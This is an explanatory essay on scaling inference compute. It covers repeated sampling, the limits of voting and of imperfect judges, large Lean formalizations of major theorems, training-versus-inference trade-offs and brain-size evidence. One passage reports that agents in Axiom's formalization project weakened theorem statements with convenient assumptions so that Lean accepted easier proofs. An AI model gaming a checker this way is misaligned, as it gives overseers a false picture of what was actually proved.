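When problems differ in difficulty, coverage rises more slowly than the average success rate suggests. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts now cover 88% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 with 8 billion weights solved competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts would have covered 96% of them.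 Ten attempts actually covered 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem and found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising over the whole range. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with 10,000 attempts. Much of that gain is probably lucky guessing, since many of the answers are short numbers and coverage counts a correct guess as a success.

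Many of the curves roughly fit the formula

$$c \approx e^{\,a k^b}$$

where $c$ is coverage and $a$ and $b$ are negative numbers that depend on the model and the test. According to Iyengar, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the shape in 2025. For any one problem, the chance of still having no solution falls exponentially. But a typical test includes many problems with a very small $p$, and these keep producing first solutions for a long time. The uncovered share then falls roughly as $k^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ depends on how many such problems there are. With $\alpha = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts halve it.

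More attempts don't help if $p$ is zero. The Pythia models solved none of the programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. All 175 AI systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 problems.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test in which an AI reviewer read 110 pieces of defective code eight times. One reading caught 10.7% of them, and all eight together caught 30.0%. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if every defect had been equally hard to spot. A curve fitted to the results levels off at 31.5%, but that limit looks too low because the eighth reading still added 1.9 points. The paper treats the limit as an extrapolation.

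Adding a second model helps only a little, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama 3 and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

### When a majority vote fails

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt gives the right answer. High coverage doesn't help someone who has 100 different answers and can't tell which is right.

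A majority vote picks the most common answer. It can work well, and on MATH-500 it helped Qwen3-8B more than looping did. But suppose that 30% of a model's attempts give the right answer, 50% give the same wrong answer and the other 20% are all different:

| Attempts | Right answer appears at least once | Vote picks the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 24% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about 1% |

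Taking a vote among more attempts helps on problems where the right answer is the most common one, but on other problems it makes the result more likely to be wrong. With enough attempts, the vote is almost always right on the first group and almost always wrong on the rest, so the overall score levels off at the share of problems where the right answer is the most common one.

When Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama 3's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of three methods for choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The methods were a plain vote, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Selection was clearly the bottleneck there, because Llama 3 had already produced a right answer to nearly every problem.

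At least on easier problems, most of those right answers came from sound reasoning rather than luck. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found over 90% of it valid. A better judge could therefore have used the reasoning to help pick out the right answers.

Adding more attempts to a vote can even raise accuracy at first and then lower it. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues showed in 2024, as Iyengar notes, that this depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The vote may reach the right answers to the easy questions after a few attempts, while its chances of getting the hard ones right keep falling with each addition.

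### Imperfect judges

Instead of counting votes, a program can ask a judge to accept or reject each answer and then pick one of the accepted answers at random. The judge might be another language model or a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check its output. Let $s$ be the share of attempts that the judge accepts and $a$ the share that are both right and accepted. Iyengar proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer after $k$ attempts is

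$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

The part in parentheses approaches 1 as the attempts increase, so the chance can't exceed $a/s$, the share of accepted answers that are right. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of right answers:

| Share of wrong answers accepted | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 32% | 32% |
| 1% | 56% | 82% | 83% |
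| None | 60% | 99% | 100% |

Even if a judge wrongly accepts only one answer in ten, most of the answers it accepts are wrong when there are 19 wrong answers for every right one. Attempts beyond the twentieth then add almost nothing.

Asking more judges doesn't always help. Iyengar used public data on eight language models that judged answers to MATH-500 problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the same wrong answer, so a vote among the judges wouldn't correct these mistakes. Nine calls to a randomly chosen judge did no better than one, changing the final score by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls scored 4.8 points higher than one when there were 64 answers to choose from.

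Another method picks the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models. It reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the language-model judges. On GPQA it reached about 43%, less than a single judge. Extra attempts can lower this method's accuracy, because more answers make it more likely that a wrong one scores extremely well.

Unit tests run the code, but they are also fallible. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Tests can also reject correct work. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the solutions that the collection lists as correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of 122 problems.

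The model can also be the bottleneck. In Iyengar's data, wrong programs rarely passed the sample tests that come with CodeContests problems. But the models never produced a correct program for most of the problems, so a perfect judge would have helped little.

If wrong answers do damage, more attempts can do more harm than good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) weighs the benefit of a correct program against the harm from an incorrect one that passes the tests. Even with free compute, the net benefit peaked at three attempts or fewer and then fell. The first attempts solve the easy problems, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the harm from a wrong program was ten times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts for almost every model was zero.

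Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would score much higher. But the formula for the ceiling applies to any model, so an imperfect judge still limits how much extra attempts can help.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more reliably. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions and proofs, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts no wrong proofs, the ceiling is 100%, and every gain in coverage means more statements proved. Brown and colleagues found that Llama 3 with 8 billion weights could prove more statements in Lean with many attempts than the much stronger GPT-4o could with one.

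A checker helps even more if it can check parts of a solution. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds with probability $0.5^{20}$, so a correct proof takes about a million attempts on average. If the model can check each step before going on, it needs about two attempts per step, or 40 in total. Extra attempts can then make a very long proof feasible, if someone divides it into suitable pieces.

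In August 2026, Anthropic used this approach to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it left out many steps that Lean needs. Dozens of agents filled in those steps over 11 days. Each agent was a copy of a Claude model that could work on its own for long periods. The agents wrote about 6 billion tokens and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, an average of about 200,000 tokens per theorem. The final proof has 13 million lines.

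The agents had to divide the work rather than all attempt the same problem, so this is more than repeated sampling. In Anthropic's early attempts, they soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built by two members of DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, and two other researchers (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me kept a map of which theorems depended on which, so that agents could see what to prove next. It also stored a plain-language description of each theorem, which helped them find and reuse earlier results.

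The early attempts already had capable agents and a reliable checker, but they contributed only about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding automatically generated code. This suggests that coordination was the bottleneck, although the attempts weren't a controlled experiment. The platform and the program that ran the agents were new software. Lean already existed, but it is a separate program that checked proofs more reliably than the model could. With all of this in place, running more agents takes little more than changing a setting.

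In October 2026, the company Axiom Math took on a larger proof, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the result has 43.1 million lines of Lean and 2.05 million declarations.

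The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to the compute used to produce it. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that Axiom Math's system used 6 to 8 million tokens on each of the first three problems of the 2025 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. That is roughly 6,000 to 11,000 tokens per line of proof, compared with fewer than 500 per line for the Fermat project. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of tokens, but a competition problem also requires finding a proof, whereas the Fermat agents had a published one to follow.

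*数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an account from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, shows that the bottleneck in Axiom's project kept changing. At first, agents added convenient assumptions to the statements and proved something easier than the project needed. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid for the altered statements, and Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines. Then Lean couldn't check the growing code fast enough, so engineers let agents share results that it had already checked. On October 13, dozens of agents wrote code all day and finished only one milestone task. Axiom split the remaining work into smaller tasks and required agents to explain how the pieces would fit together.

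Later, agents found a counterexample to a step in a 1986 paper, so more attempts to prove that step could not have succeeded. Axiom consulted two experts in the field, and a theory that one of them had developed in 1976 supplied the key idea for a way around it.

Lean can also have bugs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed that versions up to 4.33.1 would accept a bogus proof short enough to fit in a screenshot. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Such bugs matter more as attempts increase, because a system that tries millions of proofs is more likely to produce one that exploits a flaw. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists two independent checkers that the company used in addition to Lean.

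Dependencies between theorems also limit how much adding agents can speed up a proof. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports on FormaTheoria, a system that a team led from Tsinghua University had earlier used to formalize part of the same classification. One of its proofs has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each depends on the one before has 458. If every statement took equally long and could be proved only after those it depends on, even an unlimited number of agents could finish only about 66 times as fast as one. In practice, working in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast.

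Agents can get around part of this limit by using a theorem before anyone has proved it. If the theorem turns out to be false, the work built on it is wasted. In the Fermat project, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early.

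## When is extra compute for a part better than a larger model?

Anthropic needed only one computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so it paid for the agents' 6 billion tokens once. A company that runs a chatbot pays for extra reasoning every time someone asks a question. It could instead train a larger model that needs less reasoning to reach the same answers. Each token would cost more, but the company would pay for the training only once.

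### The break-even point

A model with $N$ weights takes about $2N$ FLOPs to generate a token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about $6N$ FLOPs per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust every weight, which takes about twice as many FLOPs as the prediction. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $6ND$ FLOPs.

Suppose that a company can train a model with 10 or 20 billion weights, in either case on a trillion tokens. The small model gives equally good answers if it reasons for four times as long:

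| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| FLOPs for training | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | $12 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| FLOPs per answer | $8 \times 10^{13}$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |

The small model saves $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs in training but uses $4 \times 10^{13}$ more for each answer, so the saving is gone after

$$\frac{6 \times 10^{22}}{4 \times 10^{13}} = 1.5 \text{ billion answers}$$

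If 300 million people each ask one question a day, they will ask 1.5 billion questions in five days. A laboratory that wants answers to a few thousand research questions will never reach that number.

The result depends heavily on how much longer the small model has to reason. If it needs only 2,000 tokens, its answers take the same compute as the large model's, and the saving is never used up. If it needs 40,000, the saving is gone after about 79 million answers. The calculation also leaves out the compute for reading the prompt and for attention over long texts. Most importantly, it assumes that the small model can match the large one.

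### An exchange rate from a board game

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far search can make up for less training in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. An existing program plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could measure every network against perfect play.

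All the networks had trained with searches of 64 positions per move. Jones then took saved copies of the 9×9 networks from various stages of training and let them search between 1 and 512 positions per move. A network with ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, and this rate held down to a search of one position. At that rate, a network with a hundredth of the training compute would need about $15^2 = 225$ times as much search to play equally well.

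Jones had expected extra search to take much less compute than the training it replaces. In absolute terms it does, because searching for one move takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training does, even after a 15-fold increase. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. But a program has to repeat the extra search on every move, which adds up over millions of games.

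Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, repeated the analysis in a 2023 survey of such trade-offs by Villalobos and Atkinson. The exchange rate between training and search depended on how well the program already played. For weak programs, cutting training by a factor of 10 took about 40 times as much search. For strong ones, cutting search by a factor of 13 took about 40 times as much training. At perfect play there was no trade-off left, because some search was always necessary, even with larger networks.

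*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports Neumann and Gros's finding that strength also grows smoothly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Hex therefore looks less like a special case, though the finding doesn't show that the exchange rate is the same in those games.

### Rates for other methods

Villalobos and Atkinson also estimated how much compute other methods can shift between training and use. These are the largest trades they found, converted from powers of ten:

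| Method | Extra compute | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts at a program, with only ten submitted | 28 times per answer | 10 times in training |
| Many attempts, with a cheap check on each | up to a million times per answer | up to 10,000 times in training |
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times in training | 5 times per answer |
| Removing most of the weights and retraining | 5 times in training | 10 times per answer |

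The million-fold figure is very uncertain because it comes from extending a curve to twice the range of the data. On an easier mathematics test, extra attempts eventually stopped helping. Villalobos and Atkinson could not estimate a figure for written reasoning because there was little data in 2023 on how it scaled.

Their rule of thumb was that, on most language tasks, a model trained with a tenth of the compute can perform as well if it uses 10 to 100 times as much compute per answer. Combining methods would usually raise the saving in training to a factor of 100 or 1,000 at most, because the gains from methods that work in the same way don't add up. GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3, so extra compute per answer could give a few users the abilities of the next generation early. Cost comparisons miss this advantage, because the larger model may not exist yet.

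*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later compared reasoning models by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson had predicted. The ratio in FLOPs is probably lower, since models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use fewer FLOPs per token. MIRI also found that beyond certain limits, more tokens don't help.

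### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this trade-off for language models in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 extra compute on 500 competition problems from MATH, which it could use either to revise its answers repeatedly or to search through possible solutions while another network scored each step. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many weights and answered each question once.

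To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute, including training. If the larger model has $M$ times as many weights and trains on the same text, the smaller one can use

$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R}$$

times its normal compute per answer, where $R$ is the number of tokens the model will generate in its lifetime for each token it trained on. The 3 appears because a training token costs three times as much as a generated one. With $M = 14$, the three values of $R$ that Snell and colleagues tested give very different allowances:

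| Generated tokens per training token | Compute per answer for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
| 22 | 16 times normal |

With light use, the small model with extra compute usually did better than the larger model on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on fairly hard ones. With heavy use, it could still do better on easy problems, but the larger model was usually better on the rest. On the hardest problems, even a large amount of extra compute helped the small model very little.

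The test favored the small model in some ways. Snell and colleagues had fine-tuned it to revise answers and judge steps, which ordinary models of the time did badly, so the test used a retrained model. They also chose the best method for each of five difficulty levels. They set those levels by checking 2,048 attempts per problem against the right answers, and didn't count the compute this took. They gave the larger model no extra compute, although in practice it could have reasoned for longer too.

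Much of this is now out of date because developers train nearly all leading models to reason and correct themselves, so users get these abilities without special fine-tuning. Users now mostly choose a model's size and effort level together, rather than choosing between a small model that thinks and a large one that doesn't.

Snell and colleagues compared models trained on the same amount of text, but a developer can also spend the training budget on more text for a small model. An influential rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, about 20 training tokens per weight, gives the best model for a training budget but leaves out the compute needed to use the model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million weights to find the best combination of model size, amount of training text and number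 of attempts.

Small models trained for very long did better on all eight tests than larger models chosen by the Chinchilla approach. On simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million weights scored 57.9%, while the best Chinchilla choice, with 901 million weights, scored 18.4%. Both took the same compute to train. The small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,000 per weight, and could make 27 attempts with the compute the large model needed for one. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, though it was sometimes smaller.

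Roberts and colleagues counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so their results assume a perfect judge to pick out the right attempt. All the models were also tiny by current standards, and on some tests even the winning models solved only 1% of the questions. The result suggests that many attempts and long training work well together, not that 27 attempts by a weak model can generally replace a strong one.

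Time matters as well as compute. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a successor of the s1 model on MATH-500. Longer reasoning used fewer tokens than a majority vote over several attempts to reach the same accuracy, but the vote could be 1.6 times as fast because the attempts ran in parallel.

### Why growing everything together often works better

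A larger language model usually has more layers, wider layers and more room for knowledge, while a higher effort setting adds only reasoning steps. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, tested a similar difference in networks that recognize what is in a photograph. Such a network can grow in depth (more layers), in width (more numbers calculated at each point of the image) or in resolution (a more detailed image). Starting from the same small network, they spent about four and a half times as much compute in four ways:

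| Change | Billions of FLOPs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 77.3% |
| Four times the depth | 1.8 | 79.0% |
| Twice the width | 1.8 | 78.9% |
| Twice the resolution | 1.9 | 79.1% |
| Depth × 1.4, width × 1.2, resolution × 1.3 | 1.8 | 81.1% |

Increasing depth, width and image resolution together raised accuracy by 3.8 points, more than twice as much as increasing any one of them. When Tan and Le kept increasing only one, accuracy leveled off at around 80%. They say this is because the dimensions depend on each other. A more detailed image needs more layers, so that the network can take in a large enough area, and more width to record the finer patterns.

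EfficientNet roughly doubles a network's compute by multiplying its depth by 1.2, width by 1.1 and resolution by 1.15. Compute grows with depth and with the squares of width and resolution, so it increases by a factor of $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$.

Balanced growth had a smaller advantage for ResNet-50, an older design. Extra depth alone raised its accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, and balanced growth raised it to 78.8%. Tan and Le found their own starting network through an automated search for a good design, so probably none of its dimensions was a clear bottleneck. In a less balanced system, enlarging only the weakest part could work better than enlarging everything.

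They also trained every network from scratch, which let its parts adapt to each other. The parts of a frozen model can't adapt, so the gains from lopsided growth would probably level off even sooner. The looping tests fit this expectation. On competition problems, switching from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-14B helped much more than looping some of Qwen3-8B's layers.

Reasoning is different, because a model that answers immediately is badly unbalanced. The first extra tokens can therefore add a great deal, as the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index show:

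| Effort | Score | Millions of tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium added nine points and used less than twice as many tokens, while going from high to max added two points and used more than twice as many.

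### Small and thorough or large and quick?

Companies rarely publish the size of their models, so prices are a rough guide. In September 2026, Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In early results across effort levels, the two models scored surprisingly close to each other at about the same cost per task. For about 60 cents, Sol at high effort scored 48 and Astra at low effort scored 49. For a little over a dollar, Sol at max scored 51 and Astra at medium scored 52. Only Sol could run for less than 60 cents, scoring 41 for 23 cents, while scores above 51 required Astra.

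If these figures are typical, more effort and a larger model are nearly interchangeable for tasks of medium difficulty. The cheaper model is better for easy tasks, and the hardest tasks require the expensive one.

The size of the gap depends on the tests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported at Astra's launch that Astra and Sol tied at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, citing the company's own announcement. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Astra at 53 and Sol at 47 on a revised version of the index, both at maximum effort. Astra cost about 60% more per task. Every effort level of Astra was on the cost frontier, meaning no other model scored higher for less money.

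More effort often can't close a large gap between models. Artificial Analysis also compared Astra with Claude Sonnet 5, one of Anthropic's mid-priced models. At low effort, Sonnet 5 cost 51 cents per task, compared with 82 cents for Astra. But at its highest effort, Sonnet 5 scored 38, which was 15 points below Astra at max.

A more expensive model can also save time by taking fewer steps. In OpenAI's simulations of computer work, Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks at about 40 minutes each, and Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, even at medium effort, scored higher than any other leading model on a set of difficult programming tasks.

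Anthropic's advice to customers reflects the same tradeoff. Its documentation, as quoted by the independent site claudefa.st, recommends starting with the cheaper Claude Opus 5 for most work and using Fable 5.1 for demanding reasoning and long tasks, or when Opus 5 still falls short at higher effort.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of model size. Astra was newer than Sol, so some of its lead may come from better training methods or data. The lead can also be short-lived. OpenAI soon offered GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as giving "near-Astra performance at a lower cost".

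### Can inference replace larger training runs?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers were already getting most of their progress from scaling inference. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model he assumed it was built on, and estimated what the reasoning model would score if it wrote no more tokens than the older one. The improvement at equal length measures what training added, and the rest came from writing more tokens.

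| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's. The split means that users had to pay for extra tokens on every question to get most of the improvement. It doesn't mean that the older model could have gained 28 points by writing more, because the newer model learned to use those tokens through training.

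A second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025), uses two charts OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare inference with reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line on the reinforcement learning chart is roughly half as steep, so Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference.

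Ord argued that scaling up reinforcement learning had been worthwhile only because developers started with so little. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as the rest of training, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total. Once it takes as much as the rest, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord believed that pretraining growth had also stalled, which left inference as the main way to use more compute. In his view, extra inference compute gives a model more time to solve a problem without making it more intelligent.

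Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord estimated that for ordinary training, matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Jones's rate for Hex implies 225 times as much, and Epoch AI's rate for weak Hex programs implies about 1,600 times, so Ord's figure is a reasonable but very rough middle estimate.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that longer reasoning often seems more efficient than further reinforcement learning when a model can solve the task that way at all. But it disputes that the cost will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's small o4-mini model at high effort needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost was about a third as much.

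Epoch AI estimates very roughly that, across tasks, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Part of this fall may not be real, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold estimate weak, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts and because a better training algorithm can make the line much steeper. In a smaller study, one such algorithm had more than doubled the slope.

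Ryan Greenblatt objected to a different step in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, pointing out that models now use more compute partly because they do bigger jobs. If a model does an hour of human work for $5 and a later model does ten hours of work for $50, the total cost has grown tenfold but the cost per hour of work hasn't changed. Only a rise in cost relative to what a person would charge would suggest that progress comes from using ever more inference. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from this, but he illustrated the argument with invented data, so it is more useful for deciding what to measure than for judging whether he was right.

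Ord's expectation that inference would be the main thing left to scale now looks too pessimistic, though his analysis of o1 and Sonnet 3.7 may well be right. MindStudio, a software company, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in what OpenAI calls its largest training run. Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the September index with about a third of the output tokens. Larger training runs are still raising capability, and part of the gain is that models need less inference.

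The two kinds of compute also reinforce each other. Just as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, a small language model can learn from the long reasoning of a large one. Developers pay for the extra inference once, when they produce the training examples, and every later answer gets some of the benefit at the small model's price.

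## Does more brain tissue in one region bring more ability?

A larger brain region brings new connections as well as more compute, so it is closer to retrained use than to a setting change. The same is true of the extra neurons in Bostrom's thought experiment. Brains are still useful evidence, because some regions are twice as large in some healthy people as in others. The main difficulty is that people with more tissue in a region may also differ in how that region is wired, how it developed and what they have practiced.

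Comparisons between people, unlike comparisons between species, keep the basic design roughly constant. Yudkowsky gives the evolutionary reason, which is that complex machinery can work reliably only if nearly everyone has the genes for it. If an eye needed five independent genes and each occurred in only 20% of people, one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. The inherited differences between people are therefore mostly small variations on a shared design.

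### Whole brains

In 1991, the first study to compare MRI measurements of brain volume with intelligence scores found a correlation of 0.51 among 40 college students. Later, larger samples gave lower figures. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. When they repeated the analysis with many different choices of data and method, most reasonable versions gave a figure in the mid-0.20s, and the most extreme gave 0.10 and 0.37. The middle figures are probably still a little too high, because researchers were more likely to report strong results than weak ones.

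*Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) avoided that problem with an analysis plan registered in advance. It used brain scans of 13,608 British adults and adjusted for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. Brain volume had a correlation of 0.19 with scores on a reasoning test and accounted for about 2% of the variation in them. An extra 100 cubic centimeters of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, which would be about 2 points on an IQ scale. The test lasted only two minutes, and correcting for its imprecision raises the correlation to about 0.25, close to the figure from the combined studies.

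Intelligence depends on more than brain size. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other aspects of the brain's structure and connections make up for the difference in size.

### Is size a cause?

Good nutrition or a wealthy family might produce both a larger brain and a higher test score. Comparing siblings is one way to check, because they share most of their family background. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. After correction for measurement error, the correlation within families was 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people with brain scans. It was 0.19 in another sample of 2,698 people, which used head circumference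 instead. Earlier studies had found no such tendency, but each had fewer than 100 people.

Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both traits, such as illness in early childhood. Genetic data help because the two possible directions of cause would produce different patterns. If a larger brain raises intelligence, a gene variant that enlarges the brain should usually raise intelligence too. But a variant that raises intelligence need not enlarge the brain, since it could, for example, change how connections between neurons adjust instead.

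Lee and Morris (2025) review a test of this prediction. All 24 of the variants with the strongest links to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction as brain volume, which would happen by chance about once in 17 million tries. Of 243 variants linked to intelligence, only 151 (62%) had a matching effect on brain volume.

Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakened when larger studies identified more variants. They favor the explanation that volume is a proxy for something else, possibly the number of neurons in certain critical regions. If so, the size of the relevant region should predict ability better than the size of the whole brain.

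### Regions of the visual system

The best evidence on single regions comes from vision, because researchers can measure visual areas precisely. Several areas at the back of the brain each contain a map of the visual field, in which neighboring points on the cortex respond to neighboring points in view. Researchers can trace the borders of each map by scanning a person's brain while showing them patterns in different parts of the visual field. The main areas are V1, V2, V3 and V4, numbered roughly in the order they process an image.

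Duncan and Boynton (2003), in *Cortical Magnification within Human Primary Visual Cortex Correlates with Acuity Thresholds*, asked ten people to detect a tiny sideways shift between two lines. The primary visual cortex devotes far more tissue to the center of the visual field than to the edges, and people could detect smaller shifts in the parts of the field that get more tissue. The smallest detectable shift took up about the same distance on the cortex wherever it appeared in the visual field.

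That compares places within one person's view. To compare people, Himmelberg, Winawer and Carrasco (2022), in *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity*, measured the central part of V1 in 29 people. Its area in one hemisphere ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimeters, while the area of the whole cortex varied by only about 50%. People with a larger V1 tended to see fainter patterns (correlation 0.47). The area of the whole cortex did not clearly predict this ability.

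A study of V4 gives an unusually direct picture of a bottleneck. People often can't recognize a letter if other letters are too close, even when it is large enough to read by itself. In *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance*, Kurzawski, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much space each of about 50 people needed between letters, and used this to calculate how many letters would fit into each person's visual field without interfering with each other. One person could fit 748 letters and another only 302. The first had about twice as much V4 as the second, but their other three maps were about the same size.

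Across the whole group, the number of letters had a correlation of 0.65 with the area of V4 and almost none with the areas of V1, V2 and V3. The results roughly fit the formula

$$\text{letters} = \frac{A}{c^2}$$

where $A$ is the area of a person's V4 and $c$ is the distance between neighboring letters on the map. This distance came out at about 1.4 millimeters for everyone, so each letter takes up about 2 square millimeters of V4, or roughly a quarter of a million neurons.

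Kurzawski and colleagues suggest that every visual area has its own minimum spacing between letters, and that the area with the largest minimum sets the limit. If so, letters far enough apart for V4 are also far enough apart for V1, and a larger V1 would bring no benefit. The researchers couldn't rule out a similar limit in later areas, which are harder to map.

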